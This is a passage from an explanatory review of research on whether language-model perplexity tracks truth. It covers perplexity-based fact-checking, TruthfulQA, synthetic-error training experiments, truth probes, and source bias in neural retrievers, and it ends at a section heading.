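This preference is reasonable, because a fact-checker that never recognises a true claim is useless. But the team considered catching falsehoods especially important, and the system's F1 for false claims was no better than that of always answering "false". It matched that baseline on the scientific set, at 83.1%, and fell three points below it on the political set, at 84.2%.

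### Placing the evidence before the claim

The second version was simpler. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity*, stopped training the model on evidence and put the evidence in front of each claim instead. If the evidence consists of tokens e₁ to e_E and the claim of tokens c₁ to c_C, the evidence-conditioned perplexity is:

perplexity(claim | evidence) = exp( −(1/C) × [ln P(c₁ | e₁, …, e_E) + … + ln P(c_C | e₁, …, e_E, c₁, …, c_C₋₁)] )

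The evidence affects the probability of every token in the claim, but the average includes only the claim's tokens, so awkward writing in the evidence doesn't directly raise the score. In the earlier whale example, the encyclopedia paragraph made "mammals" more probable, which would reduce the perplexity of "Whales are mammals." from 17.8 to 10.6.

The team also changed the labels from "true" and "false" to "supported" and "unsupported". A claim counted as unsupported if the evidence contradicted it or if there was no evidence for it. The only thing left to learn was the threshold, which the team chose from the range 0 to 1,000 using 2, 10 or 50 labelled examples in total. They tested the method on 172 scientific claims about COVID-19, the same number of political and social claims as before, and 6,666 claims from FEVER, a dataset that people made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. The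 results for the smallest GPT-2 were as follows, with accuracy first and macro-F1 second:

| Dataset | Always the more common label | 2 examples | 10 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, scientific | 58.7% / 37.0% | 66.8% / 64.4% | 73.0% / 68.6% | 74.7% / 73.8% |
| COVID-19, political and social | 77.4% / 43.6% | 62.6% / 53.6% | 71.2% / 55.1% | 73.6% / 59.9% |
| FEVER | 50.0% / 33.3% | 61.9% / 57.5% | 62.8% / 57.0% | 67.5% / 64.7% |

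With two examples, perplexity clearly beat the constant answer on the scientific claims and on FEVER. Conventional classifiers, which have millions of parameters to adjust, learned almost nothing from so few examples, and their accuracy on FEVER was still close to 50% with 50. But on the political and social claims, perplexity was less accurate than the constant answer at every size. Larger versions of GPT-2 improved accuracy on the other two datasets, where the largest reached 78.2% and 73.7%, but not on this one.

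Lee and colleagues suggested that human fact-checkers could use perplexity to decide which claims to check first. When they ranked claims from highest perplexity to lowest, over 80% of those at the top were unsupported in both COVID-19 datasets. In a random order, about 59% of the scientific claims and 77% of the political and social claims would be unsupported, so the ranking would save much less work on the political and social claims.

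### Wording, negation and what the score measured

The 2021 paper illustrates the idea with two sentences that differ in one word. "Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases" had a perplexity of 96.74, and the same sentence with "helps" had 201.10. If each has about eight tokens, GPT-2 assigned the true version roughly 350 times the probability of the false one. But GPT-2 computed these scores without any evidence. "Prevents the spread of" is a stock phrase in health advice, while "helps the spread of" is unusual in any context, so the model could have scored the first sentence as more likely without having learned anything about hygiene.

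Unusual wording also caused errors in the 2020 system. One claim that counted as true linked a health insurer to the family of Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law. It began with "So", misspelled the company's name and ended with the comment "Imagine that, profits over national safety". Its perplexity was extremely high, so the system classified it as false. Lee and colleagues concluded that future work should separate perplexity as a measure of sentence quality from perplexity as an indicator of falseness.

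Later studies have treated perplexity and truth as distinct. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the perplexity and factual accuracy of model-written texts on science topics, and found that lower perplexity did not predict higher accuracy. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes a stricter test of whether a model can recognise truth. It uses only false statements whose perplexity is below a limit set slightly above that of the true statement, so that the model cannot identify them by their implausible wording.

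The evidence also caused errors. The 2020 system accepted the false claim that taking ibuprofen worsens the symptoms of COVID-19. The most relevant sentence it had retrieved stated that there was no current evidence that ibuprofen worsens the course of the disease. That sentence contradicts the claim but contains nearly all of its words, so training on it made the claim more predictable. Evidence placed before a claim can have the same effect. If "Whales are not fish" raised the probability of "fish" from 0.02 to 0.2, the perplexity of "Whales are fish." would fall from 26.6 to 15.0.

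In 2021 the team tested negation systematically by adding a negated copy of each scientific claim, with the same evidence and the opposite label. For example, "5G helps COVID-19 spread" also appeared as "5G does not help COVID-19 spread". With a threshold set from two examples, accuracy fell from 66.8% to 53.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Negating a claim changed its perplexity by 122 on average, so the model responded to adding or removing "not", but the change often did not match the label. Some of the labels are questionable. If the evidence never mentions 5G, it supports neither version of the claim, yet one of the two counted as supported.

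The team also removed the evidence to measure how much it contributed. With the largest GPT-2 and 50 examples, accuracy on FEVER dropped from 73.7% to 56.7%. On the scientific claims it dropped only from 78.2% to 73.4%, and on the political and social ones from 72.8% to 72.0%. GPT-2 had no information about COVID-19, so most of its success on those two datasets must have come from something other than specific facts about the disease. General medical knowledge may have helped, but style is a more likely explanation, because health agencies' statements are worded differently from rumours. True and false FEVER claims are both edited Wikipedia sentences and should differ less in style, which would explain why evidence mattered most there.

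### Trust in the evidence

Lee's team had to decide which sources to trust before running the model. They chose scholarly articles and PolitiFact's sources, and wrote a rule to exclude social media posts. The 2021 paper explicitly assumes a credible source of evidence and leaves the assessment of sources to other parts of a fact-checking system. For the political and social claims, that year's evidence was the explanation PolitiFact's journalists had written for their verdicts, so the journalists had already checked each of these claims before the model scored it.

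This selection mattered, since removing the filter rules lowered the 2020 system's macro-F1 from 69.8% to 56.3% on the scientific claims and from about 59% to 51% on the political ones, although its accuracy hardly changed. At best, a low score meant that a claim resembled what trusted sources had written. If the collection had contained articles repeating a rumour, the same calculation would have made the rumour look true.

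Trusted sources can also go out of date. One claim in the 2020 paper was that there was currently no vaccine and no specific antiviral medicine for COVID-19. It had a perplexity of 8.4, well below every threshold the team used, and it was true when the paper came out in June 2020. It became false that December, when regulators authorised the first vaccines. A model trained on the same evidence would still give it 8.4. Neither the retrieval step nor the filter rules used a document's date, so adding newer articles would not necessarily have removed the old ones. The 2021 paper notes that its labels date from March 2020 and that some may have changed.

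### What later fact-checkers use

Zeng and Zubiaga (2022) introduced another way to classify claims from a few examples in *Aggregating Pairwise Semantic Differences for Few-Shot Claim Veracity Classification*. They represented each claim and its evidence as lists of numbers that capture their meaning, subtracted one list from the other, and averaged the differences for each label. A new claim received the label whose average was closest to its own difference. With 10 or more examples per label, this method did better than perplexity on the FEVER claims Lee's team had used. The comparison favours the newer method somewhat, since Zeng and Zubiaga computed perplexity with BERT, which had done worse than GPT-2 in most of Lee's experiments. Their method can also distinguish contradicted claims from those that the evidence doesn't address, whereas the perplexity method had only two labels.

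Most automated fact-checkers had never relied on perplexity. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard approach as natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. One of the systems Lee's team compared with their own in 2020 already worked this way.

Large language models now usually make this decision. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition in which all seven teams used one to reach a verdict from retrieved evidence, usually arranged as questions and answers. These models still predict tokens, but they predict the tokens of the verdict after processing both the claim and the evidence. Evidence that negates a claim can therefore make "refuted" more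 likely, even though it also makes the claim's own words more predictable.

The competition was much harder than Lee's tests. A verdict counted only if the system had also found adequate evidence, and the winner scored 33.2%. No team scored above 10% on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 54.6% in a later competition, which used claims that combine text and images and a different evidence threshold.

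Some newer systems also select what to look up. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web, open pages and stop when it has enough evidence for a verdict. It makes about nine searches or page visits per claim. Its average accuracy on six datasets was 70.4%, with a macro-F1 of 63.3%, compared with 65.0% and 54.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search.

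Explicit verdicts make some errors easier to trace. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which a model marks each passage as supporting or refuting a claim and gives a verdict, and fixed rules then check that the verdict matches those marks. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model correctly marked a passage as refuting this, and its written reasoning agreed, but it gave the verdict "supported". The rules caught the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. A single perplexity score would not have shown where the error occurred.

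These systems still depend on the evidence they receive. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced retrieved evidence with passages that people had selected, the accuracy of two Llama models rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. On a set of climate claims from social media, retrieved evidence reduced the same models' accuracy by 19 and 24 points compared with no evidence.

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. Web search helped some of the models, but summaries of PolitiFact's articles helped far more, raising macro-F1 by 233% on average. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the correct summary was among the first six results for 98% of claims. A model could therefore do well by copying the verdict from the right summary, and its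 answers would then be only as reliable as PolitiFact's.

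## Whether training makes true statements more likely than false ones

Lee's team gave their model evidence from sources they trusted. A model that scores claims without such evidence can favour true claims only if training has made them more probable than false ones. There is no obvious reason why training would do this, since it raises the probability of popular mistakes as well as facts.

### Popular misconceptions

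*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, using 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of them. The paper defines an "imitative falsehood" as a false answer that has a high likelihood given the model's training data. Some false answers are not imitative. For example, when asked to multiply 1,241 by 123, OpenAI's GPT-3 gave 14,812, about a tenth of the correct result. A model that predicts its training text better should make fewer multiplication mistakes but repeat popular misconceptions more often.

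The results matched this prediction. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Refusing to answer counted as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative. Within each family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but unhelpful, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

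Lin and colleagues also tested likelihood directly. They computed the probability of several true and false answers to each question and measured the true answers' share of the total. No model did significantly better than random guessing, and larger models again did worse.

These results show that likelihood can favour falsehoods, but not how often. The team wrote the questions to be difficult for GPT-3, and 437 of them are those left after the team discarded questions the model consistently answered correctly. On similarly worded questions that didn't involve misconceptions, larger models did better than smaller ones.

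Larger models no longer do worse on the benchmark. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reported in 2025 that scores now seem to improve with size, even for base models, which have only learned to predict text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, probably came close to human performance on a new version with two choices per question. But base models scored well below chat models of similar general ability. Much of the progress therefore seems to come not from text prediction but from post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to give helpful and accurate answers.

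The scores have also become harder to interpret. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could get 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The two-choice version was meant to fix this, but *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that a classifier could still pick the correct answer 68.9% of the time from six superficial features of the answers, such as length and number of negations. Negations were the most useful feature, probably because the right response to a misconception is often to deny it. The team released a reduced set of 476 of the 790 question pairs, on which the same features were almost useless.

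The benchmark has two other problems. *HalluLens* (2025) warns that some of its reference answers are wrong or out of date, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes evidence that its questions have leaked into training data. A high score today is therefore weak evidence that learning to predict text favours truth.

### Correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers

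In ordinary web text, true statements may also be more common or better written than false ones, so tests on it can't isolate the effect of truth. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov avoided this by training small models from scratch on mathematical text he generated. The main collection contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with an incorrect one.

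Krestnikov compared two kinds of error. In one collection the errors were random, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11, where the last number should be 15. In the other, all incorrect solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

Researchers usually test for a preference by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of one incorrect answer. This is misleading when there are several ways to be wrong. Suppose a problem has five possible wrong answers, and a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but can't predict which error will appear. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.1. The correct answer is then five times as probable as any single wrong answer, although a correct solution is no more probable than an incorrect one overall.

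Krestnikov corrected for this by adding up the probabilities of all the errors that his program could have produced for a problem:

correct share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(error₁) + … + P(error_N)]

In the example, the correct share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 5 × 0.1), or 50%. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50% however many errors are possible. The two measures gave very different results:

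| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: correct answer wins the pair | Random errors: correct share | One false rule: correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solutions had a real but modest advantage over random errors, with a share of 59.0%. The share was 59.4% in a second collection, where correct and incorrect solutions belonged to different problems. The pairwise comparison gave 87.4%, which exaggerated the advantage about fourfold, from 9.0 points above chance to 37.4.

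Correct solutions had no advantage over false solutions that followed a single rule. Their share was slightly below 50% because the false solutions were about half a token shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to have higher likelihoods. Among solutions of equal length, the correct solutions' share was 49.3% for the 86-million-parameter model.

Very small models assign some probability to answers that never appeared in their training text, so the low shares in the smaller models don't show that they made errors more likely than correct answers. When Krestnikov trained a model with 3.5 million parameters on error-free arithmetic, the correct share was only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for a model with 86 million. A small tendency toward correct answers could therefore have gone undetected in the smallest models.

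### What the revised study withdraws

The first version of the study argued that models favour truth because it is easier to compress. A model can solve every problem correctly with one short rule, but it has to memorise each random error separately. If this were the reason, more complicated systems of error should be at a greater disadvantage. The first version reported that they were, but the revised version withdraws this conclusion.

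The main evidence that training makes true statements more likely than false ones came from models trained on errors that followed several false rules, with one rule chosen at random for each problem. When the number of rules rose from one to two, the correct answer went from winning 47% of pairwise comparisons to winning 79%, but its share of the probability stayed at 48%. It won more often only because the probability that had gone to one wrong answer was now split between two.

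Another experiment used a single false rule and increased the number of constants the model would have to memorise to apply it. This also improved the pairwise results without increasing the correct share. Krestnikov now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments, not as a mechanism they demonstrated. He has also withdrawn the claims that models prefer correct answers at every size and that they actively favour consistent errors.

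In the second experiment, the simplest false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct. Against this rule, the correct share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters, so some consistent errors are still at a disadvantage, for reasons that remain unexplained.

A pairwise comparison is still a fair test of how likelihood would rank two texts. In the example with five errors, the correct answer has a higher likelihood than any single error. Reber and Unkelbach expected true statements to have a similar advantage when people make different mistakes. This advantage can also affect what a model writes. When models with 86 million parameters solved 500 test problems by choosing the most probable token at each step, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a consistent false rule. But the advantage disappears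 when everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

Frequency can then determine which solution is more probable under the model. When 60% of the training solutions followed one false rule, models with 3.5 million parameters gave the false solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs, and when 80% followed it, they did so in 90%. Random errors had less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct share was 36.1% at 86 million parameters, above the 20% expected from frequency alone.

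### Errors that a model can learn to predict

Krestnikov then tested whether errors score better against correct answers when a model can predict them. He compared each correct answer with the same set of about 17 or 18 possible errors, and changed only the rule for choosing which of them appeared in the training text. In the most predictable version, the wrong answer to a multiplication was the correct product plus a number from a fixed table of ten entries, selected by the last digit of one number in the problem. As an invented example, if the digit 3 meant adding 7, the wrong answer to 23 × 4 would always be 99 instead of 92.

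He trained models of five sizes, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on new problems. The table shows the lowest and highest average share across the five sizes, counting only answers of equal length:

| How the training text chose the wrong answer | Correct share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| By one false rule | 49.3% to 50.7% |
| From the table, using one digit | 43.1% to 44.7% |
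| No wrong answers in the training text | 96.4% to 99.0% |

Random errors were again at a disadvantage, but errors that followed a single false rule were not. With the table, the correct share fell below half. For two of the sizes, Krestnikov also made the choice depend on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn. The correct share then rose to between 48% and 49%.

When Krestnikov compared the correct answer with only the particular error that the table specified, the correct one still got 64% to 72% of the probability, so the shares below 50% don't show that the models rated that error as more likely. The total share was lower because the models also gave some probability to other errors. Their arithmetic predictions may have been less certain, but Krestnikov can't check this because he kept only the ratios between probabilities and deleted the models. The test does suggest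 that errors lose their disadvantage when they follow a pattern the model can learn.

### Altered Wikipedia paragraphs

To test whether the results extend to ordinary text, Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs from the English Wikipedia and replaced their named entities, such as people and places, with others of the same type. In one version he made the same replacements everywhere, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". In the other he chose each replacement at random. He trained models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters on equal amounts of original and altered text, then tested them on 2,000 new pairs of paragraphs.

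With consistent replacements, the models gave the original paragraph a lower perplexity in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they showed no preference for the truth. With random replacements the figure was about 70%, but this doesn't show a preference either. A typical paragraph had eight altered names, which could have been replaced in an enormous number of ways. A model with no preference would therefore give almost any particular false version a low probability, and the original would have the lower perplexity in nearly every pair.

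The corrected measure doesn't solve this problem, because it requires a complete list of the possible errors. Even in paragraphs with only one name to replace, there were about 2,800 alternatives. A model trained entirely on unaltered paragraphs gave the correct name 5.6% of the probability, so the measure couldn't distinguish a lack of preference from a lack of knowledge. Another weakness was that the false paragraphs were about 28 characters longer on average, and only 1% of pairs had the same length.

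Krestnikov makes no claims about the models that companies deploy, which are much larger than his. He trained his models with over a billion parameters on less than half of the training text, and trained only two for each condition. Nearly all the precise results come from mathematics, where a program can list the errors. False claims on the web are also seldom as consistent as text in which every mention of France has been changed to Japan. Most of them conflict with other things a large model has learned, which may make them easier to reject than these experiments suggest. But a false claim about a new or obscure subject may conflict with very little of what the model has learned.

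### Lower perplexity does not guarantee fewer errors

Training works by reducing perplexity, but a model with lower perplexity does not necessarily make fewer mistakes. The theorem by Veličković and colleagues described earlier shows that a model can copy some long strings of zeros and ones wrongly with almost no increase in perplexity.

The proof relies on a result by Pasten and colleagues that changing a small enough fraction of a long input barely changes a transformer's predictions. Suppose a transformer correctly copies a very long string of zeros. Changing one zero to a one barely affects its predictions, so it still writes only zeros and gets the changed digit wrong. The error is negligible when averaged over a long enough string.

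The theorem assumes a transformer that predicts each token from the ones before it and encodes token positions in a way that meets a technical condition, as most common encodings do. The model must always choose the most probable next digit and never give any digit a probability of exactly zero. The string must also be long enough, but the theorem doesn't give a practical length at which the problem begins. If the model chooses digits at random according to their probabilities, the conclusion is weaker and applies only when the model is very confident.

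The same averaging affects training. Veličković and colleagues showed that as these strings get longer, the average training signal from a miscopied string shrinks towards zero, so the model learns very little from its mistake.

They also found a problem that doesn't depend on length. Perplexity punishes confident mistakes severely, so a more accurate model can have a worse score. Imagine that a model answers yes-or-no questions, always gives its chosen answer the same probability c, and is right a fraction a of the time. Its perplexity is then:

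perplexity = exp( −a × ln c − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c) )

A model that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident has a perplexity of 1.84, while one that is right 80% of the time but always 99% confident has a perplexity of 2.53. Anyone who chose the model with the lower perplexity would pick the less accurate one.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to determine whether strings of up to 16 digits contained an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of similar length, copies with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities.

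These findings are only modestly relevant to factual claims because the mistakes are in copying and counting. The theorem shows that reducing average perplexity need not correct every mistake, even when the right answer is in the input. It doesn't estimate how often a false claim will be more likely than a true one.

### Looking for truth inside the model

A model might still contain information about truth that its likelihoods don't show clearly. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to make its predictions. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish true from false sentences using these activations. But a successful probe may have learned only to recognise probable text, which would make it little better than likelihood as a test of truth.

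*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested whether true statements were more probable than false ones in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. It used simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and their negations. Negation can reverse the relationship between probability and truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country was France, which makes the sentence false. For statements about the meanings of Spanish words, the correlation between truth and log-probability was 0.95, compared with −0.89 for the negated versions.

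Marks and Tegmark also made a control dataset of 10,000 texts that weren't factual statements. Each ended with either a model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. A probe trained on these texts learned to detect likelihood but learned nothing about truth. It distinguished true from false well on the ordinary Spanish statements, but did worse than chance on some datasets in which true statements tended to be less probable than false ones. Probes trained on both ordinary and negated statements about cities worked better on negated Spanish statements than probes trained on ordinary statements alone. They concluded that the models represent information about truth beyond how plausible the text is.

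In another experiment, they altered a model's activations to make it treat a false statement as true. In the 13-billion-parameter model, changes based on a truth probe moved the average answer 85% of the way from its normal answer for false statements to its normal answer for true ones, compared with 70% for changes based on the likelihood control. The control worked surprisingly well, perhaps because the test used Spanish statements for which truth and probability are closely related. The experiment therefore separates truth from probability less clearly than the classification results do.

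The statements were also simple and uncontroversial, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they couldn't distinguish a representation of truth from one of common belief. A probe for common belief would be accurate on city locations but, like likelihood, would fail on popular misconceptions.

Later work has found further limits of probes. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) included statements that are neither true nor false, and probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently labelled these as one or the other. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), probes tended to be less accurate when statements were rewritten to be less predictable, although the relationship was weak or absent for some models and datasets. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on single statements worked better on pairs joined by "and" than on pairs joined by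 "or".

Post-training may make it harder to separate truth from likelihood, because developers train chat models to be honest, which makes honest statements more probable. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) addresses this with a dataset in which earlier examples make false answers to the next question more probable than true ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses probes to study models that are playing a character, and lists as a limitation that the probes may track likelihood or coherence.

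### Asking the model directly

A simpler method is to ask the model whether a claim is true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which Anthropic's models were given a question and a proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability of "(A) True" is called P(True). As in the newer fact-checkers, this is the probability of a verdict rather than of the claim's own words, so unusual wording lowers a correct answer's score less.

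The team tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. On questions with a known answer, the largest was well calibrated: about 70% of the answers it gave a P(True) of 70% were correct. It was overconfident only near 0% and 100%. It was worse at judging answers it had written itself. Its probabilities for these were poorly calibrated without examples of the task, but improved when the team first showed it 20 examples. Answers it gave a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be correct than its answers in general.

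Kadavath and colleagues also tried likelihood by itself. On trivia questions, the model's correct answers tended to have a lower average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) than its incorrect ones, which helped to tell them apart but didn't give a calibrated probability that an answer was correct. Another approach was to ask the same question many times and treat similar answers as a sign of knowledge. This became less reliable for programming problems as models grew, because better models found several correct solutions.

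Question format can also change how well models do on popular misconceptions. When Kadavath and colleagues showed models the answer options from TruthfulQA together and asked them to choose one by letter, larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones. Scoring the likelihood of each answer separately may therefore explain part of larger models' worse results in 2021. However, Kadavath and colleagues caution that their analysis doesn't distinguish the truth from "what humans say", because base models learn by imitating human writing.

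Asking a model whether a statement is true, or how sure it is, isn't always better than using its likelihoods. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* reports that negating statements left their average perplexity unchanged and didn't affect probes, but made P(True) worse at separating true from false. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a study in which a model's stated confidence was better at predicting whether it would commit to an answer than whether the answer was correct. Token probabilities did track correctness after calibration.

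Unrelated text in the prompt can also change the answers. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* tested 21 models by asking whether true statements were true, false or neither, then repeating the questions after showing the models 100 statements that were neither true nor false in the real world. Some came from fiction, such as one placing Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, in the Pacific Ocean. Others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

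The models often rejected true statements they had previously accepted. For city locations, the median model rejected 27% of these statements after being given statements from fiction, and 51% or 53% after being given invented ones, depending on how the researchers made up the names. For word definitions, the figures were 34% for fiction and 49% or 67% for invented statements. The rejected statements often involved ambiguous names, such as Lima in Ohio, or rare words, such as "nard".

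Probes were much more stable. When the researchers retrained them with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true, the typical probe rejected less than 8% of the true statements it had previously accepted. The comparison isn't exact, because retraining a probe differs from adding text to a prompt. The researchers also couldn't inspect the models' training data, so they had to assume that the fictional places were more familiar than the invented ones. Even so, the models' classifications of the same true statements changed with the text added to the prompt.

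## Search models that rank machine-written text higher

Several studies have found that many search models rank text written by language models above human text with the same meaning. Unlike the fact-checkers of 2020 and 2021, search models don't compute perplexity. Machine-written text is usually more predictable, but researchers disagree about whether this explains its higher ranking.

### How a retriever scores a document

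A retriever is a model that scores documents for relevance to a query. The ones at issue here are dense retrievers, which turn each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its meaning. An encoder, usually adapted from a small language model such as BERT, computes the vectors of all the documents in advance. When a query arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the score of each document is the dot product of the two vectors:

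score(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + q_m d_m

In an invented example with two numbers per vector, a document at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 for a query at (0.6, 0.8), while one at (1, 0) scores 0.6, so the first document ranks higher. The query and document need not share any words, so a query about heart attacks can find a document about myocardial infarction. Older lexical methods, such as TF-IDF and BM25, compare the words themselves. Many search systems also have a re-ranker, a slower model that reorders the first batch of results.

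BERT originally learned to predict hidden words in ordinary text. To turn it into a retriever, developers usually continue training it on queries paired with passages that people have marked as relevant. This training raises the relevant passage's score relative to the scores of other passages, called negatives. The standard training collection is MS MARCO, a large set of questions and passages. Unsupervised retrievers instead learn from pairs that a program creates, for example by cropping two excerpts from one document.

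### Source bias

In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023), Dai, Zhou and colleagues tested retrievers on collections that mixed human and machine writing. The human texts were 5,183 scientific abstracts from the SciFact dataset and about 110,000 Wikipedia passages from NQ320K. Meta's Llama 2 rewrote each one, following a one-line instruction that didn't mention the queries. The team and their colleagues compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version Llama 2 had written, and judged the two versions equally relevant to the query in all of the SciFact pairs and 98% of the Wikipedia pairs.

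When a retriever searched only one version of a collection, it did about equally well on either. When both versions were in the same collection, the dense retrievers tended to put the machine-written one first. Dai's team named this source bias and measured it by scoring the results twice, once counting only human-written documents as correct and once counting only machine-written ones:

Relative Δ = (human score − machine score) / [½ × (human score + machine score)] × 100%

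A negative Relative Δ means that machine-written versions rank higher. For example, the retriever ANCE put a relevant human-written abstract first for 15.3% of the SciFact queries and a relevant machine-written one first for 24.7%. The difference is −9.4 percentage points and the average is 20.0%, so Relative Δ is −47.0%. When a relevant abstract came first, it was machine-written 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the retriever had no preference.

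The lexical methods tended to favour the human versions, with a Relative Δ of +23.9% for BM25 and +25.6% for TF-IDF on the same test. BM25 favoured neither version when ChatGPT did the rewriting, and *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) also describes such methods as varying in which text they favour. Re-rankers had a stronger bias towards machine-written text than retrievers did. Reordering BM25's top 100 results with the re-ranker monoT5 changed Relative Δ from +23.9% to −67.3%. In an experiment in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), however, a large language model did not give rewritten documents higher relevance grades than the originals.

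### The perplexity explanation

Dai's team noticed that the rewritten abstracts had lower perplexity than the originals. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Perplexity-Trap* that this lower perplexity is the cause of source bias. They measured perplexity with BERT, which predicts each token from the words on both sides of it instead of only those before it.

The first test used Llama 2 to rewrite the same documents at several sampling temperatures. Sampling temperature controls how often a language model chooses less probable words. At lower temperatures the documents had lower perplexity, and ANCE gave them higher relevance scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 in all three collections tested. But each correlation was calculated from only a few averages, so anything else that changes steadily with temperature would correlate with the scores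 about as strongly.

Comparing perplexity with relevance scores across ordinary documents would be misleading, because a document's subject affects both. Wang and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, a method common in economics. It requires something that changes the suspected cause and has no other way of affecting the outcome. They chose the document's source, human or machine. The first step estimates how much machine rewriting changes perplexity, and the second relates that change to the relevance scores. Since the source has only two values, the result is essentially a ratio:

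effect of perplexity = (average machine score − average human score) / (average machine perplexity − average human perplexity)

If rewriting lowered the perplexity measure by 0.4 and raised the relevance score by 0.2, for instance, the estimated effect would be −0.5.

The team made 18 estimates, one for each of six retrievers on each of three collections. Ten were negative and statistically significant: five of the six on general web questions, four on biomedical articles and one on scientific papers. The other eight were not significant. Six of those were negative, and two were positive, for the RoBERTa and ANCE retrievers on the biomedical articles. Both retrievers clearly ranked machine-written text higher in that collection, so average scores across all relevant documents don't always match the ranking at the top of the results.

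### What else rewriting changes

The ratio's numerator is the average scoring advantage of machine-written text, which is the source bias. The method attributes all of this advantage to perplexity, which is correct only if rewriting affects relevance scores through perplexity alone. Wang and colleagues state this assumption in an appendix, but the regression can't test it.

Rewriting a text clearly changes more than its perplexity. In the collections that Dai and colleagues made, a typical scientific abstract and its rewritten version shared about 60% of their combined vocabulary, and a typical Wikipedia passage and its rewritten version shared only about 40%. The rewritten abstracts also seemed to focus more on their main topics, which might make them easier for a retriever to match to a query, whatever their perplexity.

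The machine-written Wikipedia passages were also shorter, averaging 174 words against 200 for the originals. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that retrievers favour short passages, early mentions of the answer and literal matches with the query. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of length by having a language model write versions longer than the human originals. Retrievers trained on relevance labels still favoured the machine-written text in most cases, but often by much less. Length therefore explains part of the bias, a part that the regression would wrongly have attributed to perplexity.

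Small changes in meaning could matter too. In the temperature experiment, annotators compared 20 pairs for each temperature and collection and judged at least 95% of them equally relevant. That rules out large changes but not slight shifts in emphasis, which could decide between two nearly identical scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of rewriting on meaning "lack more consideration".

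### The gradient argument

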